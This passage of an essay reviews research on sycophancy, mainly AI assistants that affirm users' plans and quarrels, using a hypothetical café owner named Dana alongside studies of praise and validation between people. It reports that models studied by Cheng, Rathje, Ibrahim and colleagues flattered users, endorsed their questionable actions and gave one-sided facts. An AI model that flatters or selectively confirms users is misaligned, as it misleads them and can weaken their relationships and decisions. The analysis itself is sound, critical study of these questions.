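| Value-fulfilment theory | Little difference | Candid reply | Candid reply, especially one that suggests shorter hours | Depends on how much she values honesty |
| Fitting happiness | Little difference | Candid reply | Candid reply, if the café would bring her less fitting happiness | Candid reply |
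| Objective-list theory | Candid reply, by a little | Candid reply | Candid reply, though the list doesn't rank business against family | Candid reply, unless the comfort matters more than the truth |

In the false-belief version, every theory favours candour except in unusual cases. The theories agree because Dana still has a decision to make. A café with poor odds is likely to reduce her future pleasure, frustrate her desires and use up savings she needs for almost anything else she values. She is therefore better off knowing the truth even if she doesn't care about it for its own sake.

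Agreement among the theories weakens if a user won't listen, since hedonists and simple desire theorists then have reason to prefer affirming her. An objective-list theorist can still give some weight to what she would learn from a less affirming answer, if she takes any of it in.

The theories differ most about the closed café, because a comforting falsehood there causes no later loss, and the answer depends on the value each theory gives to the falsehood itself. Few real cases are as final as Dana's. If she might open another café in five years, the reasons for the failure could affect that decision, and most of the theories would again favour candour.

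### Whether the goods support one another

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) call on AI developers to help people flourish as well as to prevent harm, and suggest that this could steer models away from sycophancy. This would be much easier if the goods named by rival theories of well-being tended to support one another, because developers could then promote all of them without first deciding which theory is true. The paper offers some grounds for hope, reporting that although ideas of a good life vary with culture and circumstances, researchers still arrive at similar components, such as health, life satisfaction, purpose, character and close relationships.

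But similar lists don't show that the goods on them support one another. Two people can both value family and achievement, and each may still have to choose between them. Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge that studies of flourishing also find complex trade-offs, and want users and communities to decide which goals an AI system should pursue.

Dana's case only partly supports the optimistic view. In the false-belief version, knowing the odds protects her savings, makes her choice more autonomous and probably spares her much misery. If the café would keep her from her children, knowing this lets her see the conflict but can't remove it. After the café has closed, comfort and truth can conflict, though a kind and candid reply may give her some of both.

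Surveys alone can't show how far affirmation serves several goods at once. Even if people with close friends are happier on average, an assistant that makes its users happier won't necessarily bring them friends. An assistant that agrees with a user every night could lift her mood for months while she and her sister drift apart. Researchers would have to measure mood, relationships and the accuracy of beliefs in the same people for long enough to see whether a gain in one leads to a loss in another.

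## Studies of praise and validation between people

Psychologists were studying praise and support among friends, families, and therapists and their patients long before AI assistants existed. They have good evidence that people benefit from feeling understood, but much weaker evidence that people benefit from being told they are right.

### Feeling understood

Much of this research concerns perceived partner responsiveness, a person's sense that someone close understands, validates and cares about them. *Mind the Gap*, an article on attachment in relationships, adds that this understanding must include what is central to who the person is. "Validates" here means valuing the person and taking their outlook seriously. Dana's sister could think the café is a terrible idea, understand why Dana longs for a place of her own, and still be very responsive.

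People with responsive partners tend to do better. *Perceived Partner Responsiveness and Depression* (Urganci, 2021) used two waves of an American survey, roughly a decade apart, covering 2,856 married or cohabiting adults. Those who saw their partners as more responsive in the first wave had fewer depressive symptoms in the second, even after controlling for their earlier symptoms and health. But researchers can't assign partners at random, and a gloomy temperament could lead someone both to see a partner as unresponsive and to become depressed later.

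Experimenters get round this by changing how responsive a partner seems. The psychologist Harry Reis describes three such experiments, published in 2018, in his Science Trends article *The Interpersonal Side Of Intellectual Humility*. He and his colleagues asked some participants to write about a time when someone close to them had been responsive, and others about an unresponsive partner. In a subtler version, some people had the easy task of listing two kind things their partner had done that week. Others had to list ten, which is hard enough to make people wonder whether something is wrong with the relationship.

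The researchers then measured how much participants overrated themselves. Students compared themselves with the average student on 23 traits, and other adults estimated their share of 26 household chores. A third group saw the answers to 13 trivia questions and said what they would have answered without seeing them. In all three experiments, people who felt understood overrated themselves less. Reis calls this intellectual humility, a willingness to admit the limits of one's knowledge. In a two-week diary study, students were also more open to opposing views on days when they felt understood.

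The experiments suggest that feeling valued makes people less self-satisfied, but they compared responsive partners with unresponsive ones, so some of the difference may come from neglected people boasting more. Remembering a kind partner could also put people in a good mood, which might explain the effect. *Perceiving others as responsive lessens prejudice* (Itzchakov, Reis and Rios, 2024) reported five studies with 3,362 participants in total, in which perceived responsiveness increased intellectual humility and reduced prejudice. The last study included a group who recalled a pleasant social interaction, which makes mood a less likely explanation.

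Humility could matter a great deal if Dana has fallen out with her sister. *Intellectual humility is reliably associated with constructive responses to conflict* (Koetke, Schumann and colleagues, 2024) reports that humbler people responded more constructively in two studies of conflict, one among friends and family and the other at work. Feeling understood might therefore help Dana see her own part in the quarrel. By contrast, Cheng and colleagues found that a sycophantic conversation made people less willing to repair a quarrel. The link from feeling understood to making peace is still partly guesswork, because Koetke and colleagues measured how humble people already were.

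### Listening without agreeing

Experiments on listening come closest to separating understanding from agreement. In *Listening to Understand*, Itzchakov, Weinstein and colleagues (2024) ran four experiments in which a speaker faced a listener who held a different view. They define good listening as paying attention, understanding accurately and wishing the speaker well, none of which requires agreement.

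In the first experiment, 310 people watched a short video of two colleagues disagreeing about a job candidate and imagined being the speaker. They then rated their warmth and connection with the listener on a nine-point scale. Ratings averaged 6.02 for an attentive listener who checked that she had understood, 4.96 for an ordinary listener, and 4.48 for one who frowned and looked at her phone.

In the second experiment, 170 students spent ten minutes on Zoom discussing whether undocumented immigrants in Israel should return to Sudan. Each listener was a trained research assistant who stated an opposing view at the start and then offered no counterarguments. Compared with students whose listener gave little feedback and seemed distracted at least once, those with an attentive listener felt much more connected (d = 1.11, where d is the difference in standard deviations) and thought their own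 views were closer to the listener's (d = 0.78).

The researchers treat this perceived similarity as a sign that disagreement had softened. It could also be a misunderstanding, since people can easily think that a listener who nods, summarises and never argues back is starting to agree with them. Also, 44% of the students had started out neutral, so it is unclear what opposing view their listeners could have held. The evidence for real change comes from the two later experiments, with 195 and 241 participants. In these, the researchers also tested whether people's attitudes became less extreme, and they report that they did.

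The same misunderstanding could happen with an assistant. If it tells Dana "no wonder you want a place of your own" and never mentions the rents, she may reasonably take that as agreement that she should get one.

Sympathy may also do less than one might hope to make unwelcome information persuasive. *Listen for a change?* (2025) reports a field experiment in which trained canvassers had video conversations of about ten minutes with 1,485 Americans about unauthorised immigration. The researchers separately randomised whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and whether the canvasser listened well and without judging. The story reduced prejudice and changed views on policy, and these effects were still present five weeks later. Good listening led people to think better of the canvasser and to think harder about the issue, but the story was just as persuasive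 without it.

If advice about a café works similarly, warmth would make a candid reply more pleasant for Dana without making the 30% figure more convincing. A hedonist would still want the warmth. But in the false-belief version, her savings depend on her hearing the odds, which she won't learn from good listening alone.

### Affirming one's own values

The name "self-affirmation" is misleading here, because nobody in this research tells the participants that they are right. Claude Steele, who proposed the theory in the 1980s, thought that people resist unwelcome information when it threatens their sense of being good and capable, and that they should resist it less if they have just thought about something else that matters to them. Participants typically pick an important value, such as family or creativity, and write for a few minutes about why they care about it. They then read something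 they would rather not believe. Sherman, Nelson and Steele (2000) gave women who drank coffee an article linking caffeine to breast disease, and those who had first affirmed an important value were more willing to accept its conclusions.

Epton and colleagues (2015) combined 144 experimental tests on health and found that affirming one's values had small average effects of d = 0.17 on accepting the message, 0.14 on intentions and 0.32 on behaviour. At d = 0.17, a person who had affirmed their values would accept the message more than a person who hadn't about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if affirmation had no effect. Behaviour changed more than acceptance did, which is odd because acceptance was supposed to lead to the change in behaviour.

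The exercise may help in arguments too. Hanel and colleagues (2023) recorded 116 group discussions among 303 people and had linguists rate how humbly each person spoke, without knowing who had done the exercise. Those who had done it spoke more humbly. But people's own ratings of their humility were unrelated to the linguists' ratings, which is a reason for caution about any study that relies on self-reported open-mindedness.

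An assistant could use the same idea without approving anything. Before giving Dana the odds, it might ask what matters most to her apart from the café. If she writes about her children, she may find the 30% easier to accept. In the version where the café conflicts with her time at home, she may also notice the conflict herself.

The psychologists Taylor and Brown (1988) argued that mild positive illusions about oneself support mental health, and critics have disputed their evidence ever since. Dufner and colleagues (2019) combined 299 samples and found that people with inflated views of themselves tended to be more satisfied and less depressed, though they made a good impression on others only at first. Reis accepts that the tendency is partly adaptive, but suspects that it can also be a sign of doubts about whether other people value us. Dana's belief of 80%, when the evidence supports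 30%, is more than a mild illusion, and Dana already holds it without an assistant's help.

### Inflated praise

The best-known evidence that praise can do harm comes from studies of Dutch children. Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues (2014), in *That’s not Just Beautiful—That’s Incredibly Beautiful!*, counted praise as inflated if it included a word such as "incredibly" or "perfect". They asked 712 adults, most of them parents, what they would say to the children in six short descriptions. The adults gave inflated praise 33% of the time to children described as having low self-esteem and 18% of the time to those described as having high self-esteem (d = 0.46). When 114 parents gave their own children maths exercises at home, those whose children had lower self-esteem used more inflated praise, though the correlation was weak (r = −0.23).

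To test the effects of praise, researchers had 240 children aged 8 to 12 copy a Van Gogh painting at a science museum. Each child then received a note, supposedly from a professional painter, that called the drawing "beautiful" or "incredibly beautiful", or made no comment on it. The children then chose which of four other pictures to draw in a hard version, knowing that they might make many mistakes but would learn a lot.

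Praise made no difference overall, but its effect depended on self-esteem. Inflated praise ("incredibly beautiful") led children with low self-esteem to choose fewer hard pictures than plain praise ("beautiful") did, and led children with high self-esteem to choose more. The difference was reliable only for children whose self-esteem was more than 1.3 standard deviations below the average or more than half a standard deviation above it. If self-esteem followed a bell curve, inflated praise would have discouraged about one child in ten and encouraged about three in ten.

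The discouraging effect applies to only about one child in ten, or about eight in each group of 80, so the result depends heavily on a line fitted through the scores of all the others. Those eight also didn't think especially badly of themselves. The average score was 2.4 on a scale from 0 to 3, which puts the cut-off at about 1.9, still above the midpoint.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether praise should be deserved. The researchers assigned the notes at random, so "beautiful" and "incredibly beautiful" were both uncritical validation. The notes differed only in strength, and the children found them equally sincere. If anything, the results suggest that modest praise can encourage an anxious child even when it is automatic.

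*Parental praise and children's exploration* (2022) reports a later virtual reality experiment that supports that part of the finding. Children with lower self-esteem explored more after modest praise than after none, but inflated praise did not increase their exploration. Children with higher self-esteem explored less after modest praise, which the researchers had not predicted. The effect of praise again depended on self-esteem, but here inflated praise only failed to encourage children with lower self-esteem, which is less harmful than discouraging them.

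Strong praise may have other drawbacks for the confident children it encourages. *The Apple of Daddy's Eye*, a study of narcissism in fathers and children, summarises earlier work that followed children aged 7 to 11 at the start. Those whose parents considered them more special and deserving than other children became more narcissistic over time. They didn't gain self-esteem, which depended instead on how warm their parents were.

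Praise can also affect how others see the person who receives it. Schoneveld and Brummelman (2023), in *You did incredibly well!*, told 63 children about a pupil who received inflated praise while a classmate who had done equally well received modest praise or none. The children thought the pupil who received inflated praise was less smart but more hardworking than the classmate, perhaps because the teacher's amazement suggested lower expectations.

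Whether an easy picture is bad for a child depends partly on the theory of well-being. An objective-list theorist can say that the child loses something immediately, because the hard picture would have taught her more. A hedonist needs to know whether she will be less happy later, which the museum experiment couldn't measure because it ended within minutes of a single note. These findings may also apply less to Dana, since Brummelman and colleagues suggest that praise may matter less as people get older.

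### Growing closer and feeling worse

Amanda Rose introduced the term co-rumination in 2002 for the way some friends go over their problems again and again, speculating about causes and dwelling on how bad they feel. Rose, Carlson and Waller (2007) followed 813 children and adolescents for six months. Girls who co-ruminated more at the start became closer to their friends but more depressed and anxious. Greater closeness and distress in turn predicted more co-rumination. For boys, co-rumination predicted only closer friendships.

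An objective-list theorist would count the closer friendship as a gain for these girls and the distress as a loss, while a hedonist would say the friendship helps only if it brings them enough pleasure later. Rose and her colleagues worried that adults might miss the distress because the girls seemed to have supportive friends. Ratings of how supported a person feels could miss it for the same reason.

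The study was observational, so co-rumination may not have caused the distress. A difficult year at school could give two friends both more to talk about and more to be unhappy about. If co-rumination does cause distress, though, then acknowledging feelings is not always safe, even when friends never praise each other or approve a plan. Suppose Dana describes her boss's latest insult every night and each time gets an understanding reply and a question about how it made her feel. No single reply affirms anything, but she may spend months reliving the insults when she could be looking for another job.

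### Validation with work on change

Marsha Linehan developed dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT) for suicidal patients after finding that they felt misunderstood when therapists only pushed them to change, while acceptance alone left their problems unsolved. DBT is meant to avoid both outcomes by combining validation with work on change. Suppose a patient drank heavily after a row with her partner. The therapist might validate her panic by saying that it made sense, because she thought he was leaving. They would then treat the drinking as a problem to solve, reconstructing the evening step by step to find the point at which she could have acted differently, and practising what she could do next time.

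Bélisle-Pipon (2026) writes in *Fatal deception*, an article about chatbots and mental health, that validation without a push for change stops being therapeutic and may collude with the patient's illness. Dialectical behavior therapy (DBT) pairs the two for this reason, but there is less evidence for the pairing than for the therapy as a whole. DeCou and colleagues (2019) combined controlled trials and found that DBT reduced self-harm and suicide attempts by about a third of a standard deviation. Patients in those trials also had skills classes and could phone their therapists between sessions, so we can't tell from the result how much the pairing contributed.

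One small trial came closer to testing it. Linehan and colleagues (2002) randomly assigned 23 women with heroin dependence and borderline personality disorder to a year of either DBT or a treatment in which therapists validated them without using DBT's methods for producing change. The validation group also attended a 12-step programme. Heroin use fell in both groups, but in the last four months of treatment it rose again in the validation group while the DBT group kept its gains. All 12 women in the validation group completed the year, however, compared with about 64% of the DBT group. Four months after treatment ended, the two groups had similar rates of positive drug tests.

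The trial can't show whether the pairing matters, because it had so few patients and only one group had a 12-step programme. But it suggests that people may be more likely to stay in a purely validating treatment than in one where therapists ask them to change, even if the validating treatment helps them less while it lasts. If the same were true of assistants, a company that judged its assistant by how many users came back could wrongly conclude that affirmation was good for them.

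### What a friend brings to a yes

Several of these experiments worked without a real friend. The painter was invented, and the listeners on Zoom were strangers following a protocol. An AI assistant could produce the same note or careful summary. But the children and students believed a person had looked at their drawing or was listening to them, so the results can't show how people respond when they know the words come from an AI. Researchers have since studied this directly in trials lasting several weeks.

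The research on partners and close friends is even harder to apply to assistants. If Dana's sister approves of the café, her yes is informative because she has her own judgement and has said no before. She remembers the pottery studio Dana talked about for a year and never opened. The result will also affect her, since she may have to lend money or look after the children on Saturdays. An assistant may have only the few paragraphs Dana typed, and it loses nothing if the café fails.

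A friend's patience also runs out. Bélisle-Pipon points out that the people around us eventually express concern or correct us, whereas a chatbot can keep validating us at any hour. By the tenth call about her boss, Dana's sister will probably tell her to leave the job or stop complaining. That limits how long friends can keep having the same conversation, so research on friends can't show what happens when the listener never tires.

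A personal stake can also distort advice from friends and family. If Dana's sister fears that Dana will ask her for a loan, she may call Dana's sound plan reckless. An assistant has no savings to protect, so its approval could be more reliable than the sister's if it answered according to the evidence, but it loses that advantage if it validates users uncritically.

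## Experiments with a single AI conversation

Cheng and colleagues reported in Science in March 2026 that people say they trust advice less when they think it came from an AI rather than a person, but that being told they were right sways them just as much either way. They ran three experiments on affirmation in quarrels, with 2,405 American participants in total, and also compared how often AI models and people side with someone who asks for advice.

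### How often the models approved

The comparison covered 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and three sets of messages. The first set contained 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with an answer from a Reddit user or a professional columnist. GPT-4o sorted the replies into those that explicitly approved of the user's actions, those that explicitly disapproved, and the rest. The "action endorsement rate" is the share of approving replies among the first two groups.

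According to the paper's summary, models affirmed users "49% more often than humans". The 49 is probably in percentage points, since it is close to the average of the results for the three sets. On the advice questions, people's rate was 39%, while the counts in an earlier preprint by Cheng and colleagues give rates for the models between 77% and 94%, with an average of about 87%. The gap is therefore 48 percentage points, and the models' rate was more than twice the human one. A relative increase of 49% would have put the models' rate at about 58%. Scientific American reported the figure as "49 percent more likely", which makes the difference sound much smaller than it was.

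These rates leave out most of the replies. Depending on the model, 57% to 86% of the AI answers to the advice questions, and about two-thirds of the human answers, neither explicitly approved nor disapproved. Counting every reply, the models approved about 25% of the time and people about 12%. The gap was larger for disapproval, with the models disapproving about 3% of the time and people about 19%. A user like Dana might not notice much extra praise, but she would very rarely get an objection.

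The second set came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers judge whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues used 2,000 posts in which readers had ruled against the poster, and the models cleared the poster in 51% of them. One poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish on a tree branch. A human replied that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o commended the poster's intention to clean up. The human rate is 0% only because the researchers selected posts this way. A fresh group of readers would surely clear some of the same posters, so the true gap is probably smaller than 51 points.

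These posts are also close to a test of uncritical validation, because readers have already judged who was in the wrong. A full test would also need posters whom readers had cleared. If the models cleared 95% of those posters, hearing "you're not in the wrong" would multiply the odds that it was true by 0.95/0.51, or about 1.9, which would make it weak evidence.

The third set contained 6,560 sentences describing questionable actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. On average, models approved of the action in 47% of their explicit replies, ranging from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek. The researchers took the sentences from longer posts, so the models had little context for judging the actions. All these figures are for models available in 2025, and other researchers have since tested newer ones.

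### Imagined quarrels and a real one

In the first experiment, 804 people each read one of four dilemmas from the Reddit forum and imagined being the poster. In one, a man tells his family at Christmas, at his brother's house, that his wife is pregnant. His sister-in-law had a miscarriage three weeks earlier. Participants then read a reply that either took the poster's side or said the poster was in the wrong. The affirming reply to the man said he had handled the situation as cautiously as possible. The critical one called his actions poorly thought out and suggested that such insensitivity might be why his sister-in-law wasn't close to the family. Half of the replies had a warm tone and half a flat one.

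The second experiment, with 801 people, reused the flat replies but told some participants that another person had written them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI for eight rounds. In all three experiments, participants rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been. Their willingness to repair the quarrel was the average of how strongly they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves.

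The table shows how ratings after affirming replies differed from ratings after critical ones.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or flat tone | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined quarrel, "human" or AI source | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Live chat about a real quarrel | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

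The percentages are less informative than the points because they depend on where the scale starts. If it had run from 0 to 6, the 25% in the live chat would have been about 33%, with no change in anyone's opinion. We can still use the percentages to work out the averages. In the first experiment, people who read a critical reply rated the poster's behaviour at about 3.3, which is more wrong than right, and those who read an affirming reply rated it at about 5.3. In the live chat, the averages were about 4.2 and 5.2, so people whose AI had criticised them for eight rounds still thought, on average, that they had been slightly more right than wrong. Their willingness to repair the quarrel averaged about 4.9, compared with 4.4 for those whose AI had taken their side.

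Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation. Writing a message is closer to behaviour than giving a rating, but they had been told to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, and nobody received the messages.

The affirming AI may have had this effect because it rarely mentioned the other side. In the live chats, fewer than 10% of its replies invited the user to consider the other person's point of view. If Dana asked it about a quarrel with her sister, it would judge the quarrel but say almost nothing about how her sister saw it.

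### What tone and source changed

Neither a warm tone nor the supposed source made a significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the quarrel, though small differences are still possible. The best estimate is that warmth reduced the effect of affirmation on feeling in the right by 0.07 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of 0.51 to an increase of 0.38. The verdict itself clearly did influence people. Making an assistant sound less friendly would therefore do little to protect Dana from unwarranted affirmation.

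Participants also rated the quality of affirming replies 9 to 15% higher than that of critical replies. In the first experiment and the live chat, they trusted the source of affirming replies 6 to 9% more and said they were 13% more likely to come back with similar questions.

Tone mattered more here. In the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, when both replies were flat, the affirming one scored 0.61 points higher than the critical one on moral trust, which is trust in the AI's honesty and goodwill. When both were warm, that difference disappeared. The difference in willingness to return fell from 0.83 points to 0.26. After correction for the number of tests, only the moral trust result remained significant, and only just. Still, it suggests that people's apparent preference for affirmation is partly a dislike of cold criticism. A kind, candid assistant might lose fewer users than the overall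 averages imply.

Cheng and colleagues worry that users mistake affirmation for neutral advice, and say that participants frequently called the affirming AI "objective" or "fair". But in the preprint's count for the live chat, only 7% of people's written reflections on the affirming AI mentioned objectivity, fairness or anything similar, compared with 8% of reflections on the critical one. In the second experiment, affirmation had a stronger effect on people who thought the source more objective. That could be because they trusted it, or because people tend to find a reply objective when they already agree with it.

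### Agreement compared with condemnation

In the live chat, the researchers instructed the critical version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user said. They gave the affirming version the opposite instruction and told both to be polite and empathetic. Neither version judged the user's actions on their merits, so the experiment did not test how affirmation compares with candid advice, only how it compares with automatic condemnation.

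People rated themselves only after the chat, so the 1.04-point gap could have come from either AI or both. The researchers did not include a neutral comparison because they found that readers often took neutral replies as implicit approval. So if Dana describes the quarrel and the assistant withholds judgement by giving her a list of considerations, she may still conclude that it is on her side.

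The affirming AI was fairly realistic. When the researchers gave the same conversations to ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5, both approved of users' actions at rates much closer to the affirming AI's than to the critical AI's. The critical AI was less realistic, since few people would choose an adviser that always blamed them. A candid assistant would have sided with some participants and criticised others, so its effect on average ratings would probably have been smaller than the critical AI's.

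### Flattery and one-sided facts

Rathje, Ye, Globig and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, used more comparisons. In their three experiments, 3,285 people had short conversations with chatbots about politics. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot told to validate their views, another with one told to question them, and a third with one given no special instructions. As a control, a fourth group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

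The validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeable ones did the reverse. People preferred the validating chatbots and chose to talk to them. They considered these chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. This gap in perceived bias is larger than Cheng and colleagues' count of written reflections would suggest, perhaps because the reflections included only what people happened to mention.

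The validating chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. In Reis's experiments, by contrast, people who felt understood by someone close to them overrated themselves less. The methods differ too much for a firm comparison, but the results fit the idea that being understood affects people differently from being told they are right.

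The third experiment, with 1,183 people, separated validation from the one-sided facts that usually accompany it. Some chatbots validated or disputed people's views and offered facts about the topic, while others validated or disputed them without offering facts. The changes in attitude and certainty came mainly from the one-sided facts, and the enjoyment came mainly from the validation. If the same holds for personal advice, most of the pleasure Dana gets from encouragement doesn't depend on a slanted account of the café's prospects. She could have both encouragement and honest figures, which would suit a hedonist as well as someone who thinks knowledge is good in itself.

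True facts can mislead when they are one-sided. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats sycophancy as a bias in the selection of examples a person sees. If *h*\* is the user's hypothesis, a sycophantic AI picks examples from p(*d* | *h*\*), the distribution of data expected if the user were right, instead of the distribution that the world actually produces. A perfectly rational user who doesn't know this will grow more confident without getting any closer to the truth.

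The effect can be very large. Suppose Dana wonders whether cafés like hers succeed 80% or 30% of the time, and asks the assistant for ten examples. If it picks them to fit her 80%, she hears about eight successes and two failures. Taking them for a fair sample, she should multiply the odds in favour of 80% by

(0.8⁸ × 0.2²) / (0.3⁸ × 0.7²) ≈ 209.

A fair sample at the real 30% success rate would typically contain three successes and seven failures, and she should then divide those odds by about 339. The assistant can mislead her without inventing any cafés or praising her, so a company could remove the compliments from its assistant's replies and still have this problem.

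The paper tested the idea with a task in which people tried to discover a rule behind some numbers. If the rule allows any rising numbers and someone guesses that the numbers must be even, an AI that offers only examples like 8, 10, 12 will keep confirming the guess, while a random example such as 3, 7, 20 would refute it. Among 105 people who worked with an ordinary GPT model, without special instructions to agree, average confidence rose by 5.4 points between the first and third rounds, a small effect (d = 0.24), and individual changes varied widely. Unlike quarrels and political issues, the task has a correct answer, so researchers could also check whether people found it. The paper reports that people did clearly worse with sycophantic examples than with random ones.

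### Whose verdict counts as fair

Much of the evidence from Cheng and colleagues relies on Reddit readers to decide who was in the wrong. Those readers see only the poster's side, as an AI does, and their verdicts reflect the norms of an American online community. The researchers acknowledge this and report that their results also held when online crowdworkers made the judgements.

A more serious problem is how they chose the four imagined dilemmas, which had to be cases where readers blamed the poster and GPT-4o didn't. This selects cases where the AI was flattering the user, but also cases that are hard to judge. One dilemma concerns a 15-year-old girl who sometimes calls the aunt who helped raise her "Mom". On her birthday she tells her cousins, in front of her mother, that "Mom" bought her a phone, and then explains that she meant her aunt, "the one who actually raised me". Her mother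 is hurt and wants an apology, but her father and aunt think she did nothing wrong. A thoughtful adult could side with the girl, or think she was unkind but needn't change anything about herself. If so, the critical reply left some participants less accurate about who was to blame.

For the live chat, the researchers deliberately looked for ambiguous, fairly minor quarrels, such as one about going to an ex's art show without telling a partner. More than half of the 1,713 people recruited dropped out at screening because they had no sufficiently similar quarrel to discuss. Neither Reddit users nor anyone else judged who had been right in the remaining quarrels, so the higher ratings after affirmation may have been too high, or the lower ratings after criticism too low.

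The comparison between models and people has also drawn criticism. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to Science by Meng (2026), accepts that the experiments established a causal effect but raises questions about method and interpretation. Its main objection, quoted in Simanaitis's *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, is that highly rated comments and expert answers may not capture how people behave in real social life, where they are often sycophantic too. Dana's friends, for example, may well tell her that her sister was being unreasonable, whatever they privately think. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, the reply by Cheng and colleagues, argues that the right baseline depends on the role people expect an AI to play. They chose outsiders with no stake in the quarrel because many users regard AI as a neutral source, and they leave open whether friends would take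 the user's side more or less often.

Meng has a good objection to the claim that AI is more sycophantic than people in general. It weakens the experiments much less, because they compared two kinds of reply with each other and didn't require a figure for how often humans agree. The objection also doesn't show that affirmation is harmless, since if Dana's friends flatter her as often as an assistant does, they are misleading her too.

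Meng also warns that making an AI less sycophantic could make it seem less empathetic and less usable. The first experiment gives some grounds for optimism, since a warm tone removed the critical reply's disadvantage in moral trust without noticeably weakening the effect of its criticism.

### When a missed apology is a loss

None of these experiments measured well-being. They recorded participants' judgements, intentions and opinions of the AI a few minutes after a conversation. The closest measure to happiness was whether people enjoyed talking to a political chatbot. The experiments also didn't follow up on the quarrels to see whether anyone apologised, or whether apologising helped.

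How much Dana loses by being less willing to apologise depends on whether she owed her sister an apology. Suppose an apology she owes is worth 20 to her because it saves the friendship, while one she doesn't owe costs her 10 because she resents having made it. If *g* is the chance that she was in the wrong, apologising is worth

20*g* − 10(1 − *g*) = 30*g* − 10,

which is positive only when *g* is above one-third. An AI that discourages her from apologising does her harm above that figure and does her good below it. This is why it matters that nobody established who was at fault in the live quarrels.

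Theories of well-being explain the 20 differently. For a hedonist, it stands for Dana's pleasant years with her sister and the misery of a long estrangement. A simple desire theorist counts it only if Dana still wants the friendship, and the conversation might weaken that desire along with her wish to apologise. An informed-desire theorist asks whether she would want to make peace if she knew how her sister saw the quarrel, which the affirming AI hardly ever mentioned. An objective-list theorist would count the friendship even if Dana had stopped caring about it, and would add a smaller loss because she is wrong about her own conduct.

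In a commentary in the same issue of Science, *In defense of social friction* (2026), the psychologist Anat Perry argues that people learn how to deal with others from social friction. If she is right, the main harm of affirmation may come from what people fail to learn, rather than from any one quarrel. A person can make a missed apology next month, but she may go on interrupting people for decades if no one tells her she does it. An experiment with one conversation can't detect that kind of harm.

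But friction teaches people something useful only when the objections are fair. The 15-year-old might learn from her mother's hurt to choose her words more carefully, or she might learn that she has to hide her affection for her aunt. The critical AI in the live chat also provided friction, but it condemned everyone, so people couldn't learn from its objections whether they had behaved badly. Dana would learn more from her sister, who was there and knows what Dana said. An affirming assistant does the most damage to that learning if it makes Dana less likely to call her sister.

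## Trials of affirming AI over several weeks

People who confide in an AI tend to do so repeatedly, and between conversations they also talk to friends who may disagree with it. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues studied affirmation under those conditions. Their May 2026 preprint, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, reports five studies with a total of 3,075 American participants, the longest lasting three weeks. They preregistered all five, recording their plans before collecting data. Ibrahim and colleagues varied the AI's affirmation, whereas other trials of similar length varied how friendly the AI was, how much it knew about the user, or what people talked about.

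### The support people look for

Researchers first asked 228 people to describe a personal situation on which they wanted advice. Some then rated how important different kinds of support would be from someone close to them, and the others rated the same kinds of support from an AI. Participants rated emotional support (understanding and care) as much more important from a person than from an AI (d = 0.77), and did the same for esteem support (validation and recognition of one's strengths; d = 0.64). Ratings for practical advice and new perspectives did not differ significantly.

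Another 391 people discussed a situation with either an affirming AI or a neutral one. They rated the affirming AI higher on emotional support (d = 0.54), esteem support (d = 0.73) and certainty about what to do next (d = 0.39), but not on practical advice. So the affirming AI was better at providing what people mainly want from friends and family, but not at giving practical advice, which they want equally from an AI.

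This may affect how people approach their friends. In a further study, 592 people named someone they would normally ask for advice, then discussed their situation with one of the two AIs. Those who got the affirming AI expected to need slightly more effort to make this person understand them (d = 0.18), and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough (d = 0.26). Both differences were a little larger when the person was a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner. The researchers measured only expectations, so we don't know whether anyone cancelled a conversation. But if Dana feels she has talked about the café enough, her sister may never get to bring up the pottery studio.

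### Three weeks of personal advice

For the main trial, Ibrahim and colleagues recruited a sample that matched the American census on age, gender and ethnicity. They randomly assigned 1,364 people to an affirming AI, a neutral AI, a challenging AI or no AI. Those with an AI had four conversations a week for three weeks, and each conversation was at least seven turns long. The AI had no memory of earlier conversations.

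Participants chose their topics from a list of 16. The researchers had designed the list around actions that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical validation could do some harm. The trial is therefore most relevant to cases like Dana's false belief or conflicting aim, and much less relevant to people whose plans are mostly sound.

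People who talked to the affirming AI felt better and more understood afterward than those who talked to the other AIs. They also found the conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice. But their affective well-being, or how good or bad they felt more generally, was no different. The table compares the affirming AI with the neutral one.

| Outcome over the three weeks | Affirming AI compared with neutral AI |
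|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the AI | Higher from the start, and rose faster |
| Preference for asking the AI over close friends and family | 0.37 points higher on a 7-point scale (d = 0.19) |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 0.19 points lower on a 7-point scale (d = 0.20) |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference (d = −0.03) |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference (d = −0.08) |
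| Intellectual humility | No significant difference (d = 0.01) |
| Rating oneself above the average person | No significant difference (d = 0.06) |
| Affective well-being | No significant difference |

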